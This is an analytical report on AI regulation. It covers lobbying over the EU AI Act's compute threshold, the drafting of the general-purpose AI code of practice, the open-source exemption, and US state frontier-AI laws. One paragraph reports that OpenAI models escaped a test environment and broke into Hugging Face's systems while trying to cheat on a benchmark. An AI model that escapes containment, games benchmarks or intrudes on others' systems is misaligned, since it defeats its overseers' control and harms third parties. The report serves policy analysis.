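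A widely read AI policy paper of July 2023 had suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold for potentially dangerous models, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Negotiators chose a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, which is hard to explain if industry dictated it. No company asks for 10^25 in the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes. However, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned attempts to raise the compute threshold, but did not name a company or a number.

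In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, still considered the threshold too high. He believed that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. A threshold of 10^24 would also have applied the stricter duties to GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which millions of people were already using. He called the lower tier's duties "extremely toothless" because they include nothing on cybersecurity or testing for dangerous capabilities.

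Hacker mainly argued that fixing a fault in a model costs less than fixing it in every product built on that model. If 1,000 companies build products on a model that gives instructions for making a weapon, either the developer fixes the problem once or each company has to add a filter. Hacker also cited an estimate by The Future Society that compliance would cost roughly 1 percent of a model's total development costs, even at 10^24 operations. If the estimate is accurate, the cost argument for a high threshold is weak, although a start-up might reasonably worry more about delays and legal risk than about the direct cost.

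Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted in early 2024 that the EU would instead have to regulate far more companies and models than it had anticipated, because many companies could afford a $10 million training run. Clark guessed that Mistral had already spent more than that on its Mistral Large model. If so, Mistral, which had helped persuade France to oppose the rules, may have been close to the stricter tier within months of the deal.

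Hacker considered the models on the market in December 2023, while Clark considered what developers would soon be able to afford, so their claims did not really conflict.

### Who won?

Corporate Europe Observatory says that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies "captured" the process. It argues that the December deal removed most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, left only transparency rules for most models, and applied the stricter duties only to GPT-4. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported right after the deal that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the three governments.

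Each reading depends on a different comparison. The final text is clearly a dilution of Parliament's version of June 2023. Parliament's version applied the duties to find and reduce risks to every foundation model. The final text applied them to somewhere between one and four models and dropped the duty to involve independent experts.

The Act is a defeat for the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which had asked for codes of conduct instead of rules. It imposes rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and keeps the codes only as a way for developers to show that they comply. Even the lower tier has binding duties, which Microsoft and Aleph Alpha had both opposed. The Act is also stricter than the Commission's first draft, which gave model developers no specific duties, and the Council's 2022 version, which a developer could avoid through its terms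 of use.

Agence Europe is therefore right about the form of the rules, and Corporate Europe Observatory is more accurate about how many models they covered at first. Neither account shows that industry as a whole got what it wanted, and "captured" is too strong a word for the process, because the companies' main request, to regulate applications and not models, failed.

The companies' reactions are consistent with a compromise. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called it "fine" and added that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory treats both remarks as signs of victory. Andrulis's remark comes close to a participant's account of successful lobbying, although he did not say whose work he meant or what it had improved. Mensch's is weaker evidence, because a company can also find a well-designed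 law manageable. If Hacker's figure of 1 percent is right, even stricter rules might have been manageable.

Most plausibly, the start-ups helped harden the French and German positions, and the two governments then used their influence in the Council to get a lighter version of Parliament's rules. The governments' role in the Council is well documented. The evidence that the start-ups influenced them is mainly the meetings and the similarity between Aleph Alpha's papers and the German position, which is not enough to attribute the hardening to the start-ups.

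In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The technology journalist Luca Bertuzzi had reported that Microsoft, Google and other large companies lobbied less towards the end of the talks. That is consistent with a hidden arrangement, but the large companies could also have lobbied less because Mistral, for its own reasons, was already making their case.

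### Why a fixed threshold reaches more models each year

The threshold is fixed, but reaching it gets cheaper as chips improve, and developers' budgets have grown. A company that trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and then quadruples its training compute every year will cross 10^25 after about 20 months. Companies that copy the leaders a few years later will cross it too, even if their models are never close to the most advanced of their time.

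Counts of the models above the threshold have risen accordingly, although they differ. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) cites the research institute Epoch AI for a count of 12 notable models in April 2026. A month later, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cited Epoch AI for a count of more than 30. The number can hardly have grown that much in a month, so the first count probably used a narrower list or required stronger evidence. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of many models because the developers do not publish it. Even 12 is several times the number in December 2023, so Clark's prediction has held up well.

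A second kind of drift runs in the opposite direction, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute, for instance by training smaller models on more and better data. A model just below 10^25 today can do things that a model just above it could not in 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted for this reason that any compute threshold would decay. Over time, the threshold covers more models that are ordinary by current standards, and it also misses some that would once have counted as extraordinary.

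Whether this is a reason to raise the threshold depends on the purpose of the stricter tier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and by that definition a GPT-4-level model no longer belongs in the tier. Regulators also have a limited number of people who can interpret safety tests, and every additional model takes up some of their time. But if the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, the model is no less dangerous after a better one comes out. Training has also become more efficient, so a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 is likely to be more dangerous than one trained with the same amount in 2023.

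### The campaign to raise it

In a paper of 20 January 2025, before the rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). France's economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as Mistral at the time.

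Germany joined in. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that both governments wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The governments' motive was much the same as in 2023. The threshold had spared European developers when negotiators chose it, but it was starting to cover them.

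The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Under Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it must amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Parliament or the Council could object to the amendment but could not rewrite it. Companies and governments that want a higher threshold therefore mainly have to persuade one institution, and the change would attract much less attention than the 2023 talks.

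The Commission planned to brief governments on the subject in September 2025. In February 2026 it set out its priorities for the year in an internal note, including a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In the same note, it postponed work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Those criteria could make the Act less dependent on the compute threshold by letting the Commission designate a small but dangerous model or explain why a large one is harmless.

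By April 2026, experts and governments were still urging the Commission to update the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules that August and does not appear to have changed the threshold by December. Developers whose models have crossed it since 2023 therefore have the full set of duties, unless they can convince the Commission that their model poses no systemic risk.

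## The EU code of practice and technical standards

Developers of systemic-risk models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the AI Act does not list those risks or specify how much testing is enough. Its requirements for high-risk systems are similarly general. A code of practice fills in the details for general-purpose models, and harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, do so for high-risk systems. Companies therefore had good reason to keep lobbying after the Act passed, since the wording of the code or a standard can determine what a duty means in practice.

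Under Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers of systemic-risk models may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard for their models. The code offers less protection than a standard would. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Developers may also prove compliance in another adequate way without following the code.

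### Drafting the code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office required them to have no financial interest in the matter.

Work began in September 2024, when a public consultation closed with 427 submissions. The experts published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft drew 354 responses and the second 336. The Act required a final version by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July.

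About 1,000 people took part in drafting the code, but not on equal terms. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in April 2025, draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. It describes separate workshops where model developers met the chairs. Fifteen US companies were on the reported list of invitees, nearly half the total. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office normally considered only the ten most popular. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

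Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had much better access to the people writing the text. There is a case for giving them separate workshops, because they know how they test their models and would have to carry out whatever the code required. Insiders say the minutes were withheld from other participants despite a promise to share them, which is harder to defend.

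*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels". This is difficult to reconcile with the third draft, in which the chairs list provider workshops separately from the working groups.

The investigation also found that consultants who supported the AI Office had ties to model developers. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and handled communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments. The investigation does not show that any summary favoured a company. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties could be problematic but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

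### The threat not to sign

In a confidential lobbying paper in early 2025, Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" and "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". Its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its own participation.

Such threats mattered because the code is voluntary. It would have been nearly useless without the largest developers, so the drafters had to consider what those companies would accept. One civil society participant thought the officials wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". A company cannot bargain this way over a binding law, although it can threaten to leave the market, as OpenAI briefly did in 2023.

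The US government also put pressure on the EU. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance criticised European technology regulation, and Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". In April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the code. The third draft had already appeared in March, so the letter could not have influenced it, but the earlier pressure could have. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

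### Three disputes, from draft to final code

| Issue | Second draft | Third draft | Final code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination becomes optional | Four, without discrimination | Weakened |
| Outside evaluation of models | A separate commitment | Narrower | Required, with two exceptions | Kept, but narrower |
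| Copyright | Covers web crawling, datasets from third parties and infringing output | Weaker check on third-party datasets | Covers web crawling and infringing output | Weakened on datasets, otherwise largely kept |

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required developers to assess the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; loss of human oversight; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked member governments, in identical wording, to make the discrimination assessment optional, and the third draft did so.

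The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source. It does not show that they caused the change, because the shared wording appears in their lobbying papers and not in the code, so this is a matched outcome. The drafters were sometimes more open about their reasons. In the second draft, for example, they dropped a rule that a developer's safety report must match what it used internally, because respondents had warned that legal departments might make staff get approval before researching risks. This ties the change to the comments, although the drafters did not name the respondents.

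There was also a legal argument for removing discrimination from the code's systemic risks. The Act defines these risks as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that the largest models amplify existing risks because so many applications build on them. This objection is strong, because if hundreds of employers use hiring tools based on the same biased model, an applicant whom it underrates may be rejected by all of them. The Act's definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, so the text supports both sides to some extent.

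Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act sided with the campaigners. In a letter to Virkkunen in March 2025, which Fortune published in full, they called narrowing the law through a code "dangerous, undemocratic". They insisted that developers had to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that making this optional "was never the intention". Their account of legislators' intent deserves weight because they took part in the talks, but they could speak only for Parliament.

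Schaake responded favourably to the letter's suggestions on the law's scope and said the drafters would keep talking to everyone involved. The Commission reserved its position until the final draft. After a meeting with the AI Office, the letter's first signatory, Brando Benifei, was optimistic that the drafters would reverse the changes.

According to an analysis by ALLAI (2025), the final code specifies four risks that need particular attention: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code again includes risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes among the broader kinds of risk that developers have to consider, but it does not return large-scale discrimination to the main list.

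Industry had less success on outside evaluation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the third draft narrowed the requirement. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), campaigners objected that outside assessors would examine only risks the developer had identified.

The final code still requires independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a developer that cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first makes sense because repeating the same tests on a similar model would reveal little, but the second is easier to abuse. A developer that offers evaluators two weeks' access at short notice might find nobody, and the AI Office would have to decide whether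 its effort was reasonable.

Even with these exceptions, the code requires more of its signatories than the Act explicitly does. Microsoft lobbied in 2023 to keep independent experts out of the Act but later signed the code, which requires them.

Copyright was the most contested subject. The lobby group BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter, and a participant from a non-profit said the industry's resistance on other points was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Under the second draft, developers were to seek assurances from anyone who supplied a training dataset and assess whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, developers were to examine random samples. Google and Microsoft argued that the draft's copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". That was an exaggeration, at least for datasets, because the draft called only for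 reasonable efforts and expressly did not require checking every work.

In the third draft, developers only had to make reasonable efforts to obtain "adequate information" about datasets compiled by others. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the final chapter requires developers to crawl only lawfully accessible content, respect machine-readable opt-outs and avoid websites flagged for copyright infringement. The overview mentions no check on datasets compiled by others, although a developer can get pirated books from such a dataset without crawling any websites. Copyright law still applies to those books, but the code does little to help an author find out that a developer used them.

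Corporate Europe Observatory also complained that a ban on infringing uses of a model had become a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output. The second draft had these as separate measures, and the final code has a version of both. Developers must prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service and take technical steps to make infringing output less likely.

The drafters of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. That may well be true, since few comparable frameworks existed, but the earlier drafts could still have been stronger.

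### Who signed, and what refusal costs

The Commission announced 26 signatories to the code on 1 August 2025, Euronews reported. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

An earlier copy of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories, and a later copy listed 21. The organisations missing from the later copy are little known, and every large developer that signed in full was still listed. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on either list.

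Meta must comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is the same for signatories and non-signatories. The main disadvantage of refusing is that Meta has to develop its own way of proving compliance and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The prospect of smaller fines puts some pressure on companies to sign, but the US government's accusation that the Commission forced American companies to do so is too strong, since Meta refused and continued to operate in the EU.

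The consequences of refusing to sign the code depend on enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. An office this small takes longer to assess a company's own method than to check it against a common code. The Commission has since sent its first reported requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*, Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. This would fit a policy of going easier on signatories, but the Commission did not name the recipients, so it is not clear whether Meta was among them.

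Companies that signed also keep some bargaining power. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office must review the code at least every two years, but signatories have to agree to any new version and can withdraw at any time.

### Standards for high-risk systems

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which they develop in a joint committee called JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and cast the formal votes. Many of the experts work for companies, which, unlike most charities, can afford to pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

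That is evidence of access, but it does not show which clauses companies changed. The committee's working drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare successive versions as they can with the code of practice.

Influence over a standard could matter more than influence over the code. According to a guide by Standard Intelligence, when a company follows a harmonised standard, the burden of proof shifts from the company to the authority, which has to demonstrate non-compliance. If a standard for hiring software let each company choose its own test for bias, a company could pick one that its product passes, and the authority would then have to prove that the product breaks the law anyway.

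Late standards were the main argument for postponing the high-risk duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's original plan to tie the delay to the standards' readiness. That plan would have given companies with experts on the standards committee an incentive to work slowly, because they could have postponed their own duties up to a final deadline. There is no evidence that any company did this, and the need for agreement among many countries on a new subject is enough to explain the lateness. Parliament and the Council removed the incentive when they fixed the dates. Companies now have a reason to want the standards finished, because the duties will start with or without them.

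## The exemption for open-source AI

Developers who publish their AI for anyone to use and change have fewer duties under the AI Act than those who keep it private. Volunteers and non-profits wanted this exemption because they could not have met some of the proposed duties. Companies that give models away for commercial reasons wanted it too, but whether they benefit often depends on their licence terms.

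An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. It is open source only if its licence also lets people use it for their own purposes, modify it and pass it on. A company can publish a model's weights and still forbid competitors to use them.

### Two exemptions

The Act treats AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, separately from the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules. Most of the systems it exempts had hardly any duties to begin with. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is high-risk, so a company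 that offers it free and open-source has to meet the same requirements as one that charges for it.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) deal with models. The table uses the text of Article 53 from the European Commission's *Article 53* and the text of Article 54 reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Duty of the model's developer | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
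| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No, as for any model without systemic risk | Yes |

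The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the exemption covers only some duties. Anyone can examine an open model, so the Commission sees less need for documents describing it. But the weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain.

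### Who asked for what

The question of exempting open models arose once the Council and Parliament began adding duties for model developers. The Council's December 2022 version covered general-purpose AI even when developers released it as open-source software. In June 2023 Parliament exempted open-source components but added that the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models". Bjarnason's blog post *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models* quotes the clause in full.

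On 26 July 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds language models, and five other organisations published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The other signatories were Creative Commons, the research group LAION, the think tank Open Future and two companies that host other people's code and models, GitHub (which Microsoft owns) and Hugging Face. Open Future (2023) said in its announcement that the paper was a response to Parliament's rules for foundation models.

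The signatories' objections were practical. A volunteer project has no staff to run a quality management system and may have no money for outside auditors. It often trains models on borrowed computers, whose energy use it cannot measure itself. Parliament also wanted developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had operated for nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity to keep such records.

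They accepted requirements for risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency for all foundation models, including open ones, that developers put on the market or into service. They argued that heavier duties should apply only to models that a company deploys commercially or that pass a threshold set by the AI Office.

Several companies made related requests. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI, which develops image generators, welcomed Parliament's exemption for components but warned that the draft could "unintentionally stifle" innovation in open models. *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*, by two policy staff at Google DeepMind (Law and Krier, 2023), also argued for treating open-source models differently. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* asked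 for proportionate duties for models released under open-source licences and "other permissive licenses", which could have covered more models than the final definition does.

The carmakers' association VDA wanted the Act to exempt open source unless somebody uses it in a high-risk system. VDA said an earlier Council draft had contained such an exemption and asked for it back. It argued that developers might otherwise face liability claims, and that open models make it easier to find and correct bias.

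Mistral went further and opposed rules for models of any kind. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a language model to the programming language C. He argued that governments ban malware written in C but not C itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a language model can write malware for someone who can't program, and C can't.

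Meta's requests about open source are harder to identify. The objections that Corporate Europe Observatory highlights from the company's 134-page table concern copyright and environmental reporting. Meta said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright".

By 7 December 2023, during the last negotiating session, the draft exempted open-source models unless they were high-risk or were used for banned purposes, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Europe's AI Legislation Exempts Open-Source Models*. The adopted exemption is narrower, since open-source models must still meet the copyright duties and systemic-risk models do not qualify.

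Accounts differ on who was responsible for the exemption. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied for large-scale open-source exceptions, and attributes the result largely to France, Germany and Italy. Members of Parliament have since written that Parliament added the exemption. The dates support their account for components, because Parliament's text was ready in June 2023, before the three governments made their joint demand that autumn. The extension to models came during the trilogue, when those governments had a lot of influence. But the coalition, Stability AI and others were asking for something similar, and nothing on record shows whose request mattered.

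### Volunteers and companies

The non-profits got more than they had asked for. They had accepted technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, but the Act requires neither from developers of ordinary open-source models. This is largely because of the Act's two-tier structure, which also exempts closed models below the compute threshold from risk assessment. Creative Commons (2023) welcomed parts of the December deal but called the threshold arbitrary.

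A less noticed threshold may help non-profits more than the exemption does. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose only if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission raised this figure after a public consultation. Several models it had earlier given as examples used less compute, but they came from academic groups and research non-profits, and the Commission decided that such models were not typical of those the Act should cover.

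EleutherAI trained its largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × (12 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. EleutherAI would therefore normally have no duties as a model developer for Pythia, even without an open-source exemption.

The companies' results were more mixed. Mistral can use the exemption for models it releases on open terms, but not for closed ones such as Mistral Large. It negotiated its partnership with Microsoft while it was lobbying, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Meta failed to get the copyright duties removed, and they apply to both open and closed models.

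VDA got roughly the rule it wanted for systems, but not for models. Even that success may make compliance harder for its members. If a carmaker builds a high-risk system on an exempt model, it has to meet the requirements, but the model's developer does not have to supply the documentation that would help.

### What counts as open source

Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution". The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. These conditions are open to interpretation, and 31 members of Parliament asked the Commission in April 2025 to settle what they mean. In their letter, published as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they accused a handful of very large companies of calling their AI open source while restricting its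 use. Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, who had disagreed over how to regulate ChatGPT in 2023, both signed.

Their main example was Meta's Llama. They wrote that Meta prohibited people from using Llama to train other AI systems and required anyone who built a highly successful product on it to negotiate a special licence.

The Commission published its guidelines three months later. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. These are the main rules on licences and payment:

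| Term or practice | Does the model keep the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| Users must verify their identity before downloading | Yes, if the check is reasonable and does not discriminate unfairly |
| The licence bans uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the ban is proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory |
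| Only research or non-commercial use is allowed | No |
| Products with many users need an extra licence | No |
| Users may not pass the model on | No |
| The developer sells optional support or premium tools | Yes |
| The model is available only on the developer's own platform, for a fee or with paid advertising | No |
| Users must hand over personal data | No, unless the developer needs it strictly for security |

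Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, so the model is general-purpose but below the systemic-risk threshold. The company publishes the weights and adequate instructions under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the legal notices. It earns its money from optional support contracts. The company qualifies for the open-source exemption, so it only needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

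The second company also lets people download its model for free, but adds the two terms that the members of Parliament criticised in Llama's licence. The requirement that successful products get a special licence is almost exactly one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term. The ban on training other AI probably disqualifies the model as well, since its purpose is to protect the developer from competition, not to prevent harm to the public. So the company has to write the full documentation, even though most of its users would never notice the restrictions.

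Restrictions with an ethical purpose are harder to judge. BigScience, a project involving more than 1,200 researchers, built the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and released it under a "Responsible AI License", which bans a list of uses, including giving medical advice. The Commission accepts safety terms in principle, but it also generally wants a licence to permit use for any purpose. A ban on all medical advice might be disproportionate, because it covers a leaflet about hay fever as well as a cancer diagnosis. A research project that tried to prevent harm could therefore lose an exemption that a company with a simpler licence gets.

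The guidelines gave the members of Parliament about half of what they wanted. The disqualifying terms match their complaint about licences. They had also objected that companies withheld code and information about training data, but the Commission does not require developers to publish either in full. The letter may have influenced the guidelines, but the Commission also held a public consultation that spring, and a licence with commercial restrictions was always hard to reconcile with the wording of the Act.

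Meta was already calling Llama open source in July 2023, when Parliament's text still denied foundation models the exemption. The Act may have given Meta another reason to keep the label. *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025), written before the guidelines came out, examines the theory that Meta uses the label to get the exemption. But the label is also good publicity, and a company of Meta's size can easily afford the documentation the exemption would spare it.

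### Is the exemption a good idea?

Supporters say open models are easier to check. The coalition's paper describes a reporter who investigated Lensa, an app that turned women's photos into sexualised pictures. The app used an open image generator, so the reporter could search its training data and find the kind of images responsible. This is a good argument for openness but only a partial one for the exemption, because the reporter needed the training data rather than a summary of it, and a developer can qualify without publishing that data.

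Open models also help competition. Adapting an existing model costs much less than training a new one, and developers have adapted EleutherAI's models to Spanish and German. A small company that can run a model on its own computers does not depend on one supplier's prices. Developers also argue that they cannot control how others use a model after release, so the duties should fall on whoever turns it into a product. That argument is fair for a hiring tool but less convincing for dangers that the developer could have found by testing the model before release.

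Critics respond that if a closed model turns out to help people make weapons, its developer can change it or switch it off, but copies of an open model stay in circulation. Arda adds that malicious users can download an open model and disable its safety features.

This objection applies more to open release itself than to the EU's exemption. The Act does not prohibit publishing weights, and a model with systemic risk loses the exemption completely. For other open models, the exemption removes paperwork, such as technical documentation, that would not prevent an attack. The danger is greater if models below the threshold become capable enough to cause serious harm, but closed models below the threshold would then escape testing too. Lowering the threshold or designating particular models would be a better remedy than abolishing the exemption.

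The exemption can also be criticised because it depends on the licence rather than the developer's size. A start-up that sells access to a closed model has to document it, while one of the world's richest companies can give away a similar model without doing so. The large company may even be giving it away to undercut the start-up. But hundreds of small companies may build on the free model, and the rules on licences at least stop a large developer from claiming the exemption while shutting out rivals. Limiting the exemption to non-profits and small firms would target the relief better, but it would make large companies a little less willing to publish models on truly open terms.

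### The open letter of July 2026

The AI omnibus did not change the wording of either exemption. By then the argument about open models had intensified in the United States, where the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories asked policymakers to fund shared datasets and computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter concerns American policy and contains no request about the AI Act, although the European companies Mistral, SAP and Siemens signed it.

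The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. EleutherAI, GitHub and Hugging Face signed both this letter and the 2023 paper, which was more specific about the duties open developers should accept.

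Commercial interests partly explain which companies signed. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and could lose business to free ones, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open-weight models are harder to control because developers cannot revoke or update them. His argument and Nvidia's may both be right even though each suits the company making it. A company's business model does not fully predict its position, since Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models but signed.

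That same month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, an incident both sides could cite. Axios calls it a live test of Amodei's argument, but the models escaped from their developer's own test, so it is better evidence about containment than about published weights. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it ran open models on its own computers instead. Being able to do this is an advantage for defenders, although attackers can run the same models.

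### Open models above the threshold

Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, an open-weight model from 2024, is well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, so Meta could not claim the exemption for it even if its licence met the exemption's terms. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

For newer models whose training compute is unpublished, the total number of parameters can be a poor guide to that compute. Many large open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Further training would add to the total.

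A developer whose open model does cross the threshold has to do most of its safety work before release. It can test the model and filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but users can remove safeguards added later. The duty to protect the model against theft also loses most of its purpose once anyone can download the model.

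## Size thresholds in the California and New York frontier AI laws

California and New York have both passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. Like the EU, both states define these models by training compute, but their threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. Legislators have also tried thresholds based on the cost of training and the developer's revenue. California's governor vetoed the state's first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A much lighter bill, SB 53, became law a year later, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025.

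### What SB 1047 would have covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the bill that spring covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model of that size. The second test could have applied to a small developer with an unusually efficient training method. An April version, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also let developers make a "positive safety determination" about their own models, which would have exempted them from most duties.

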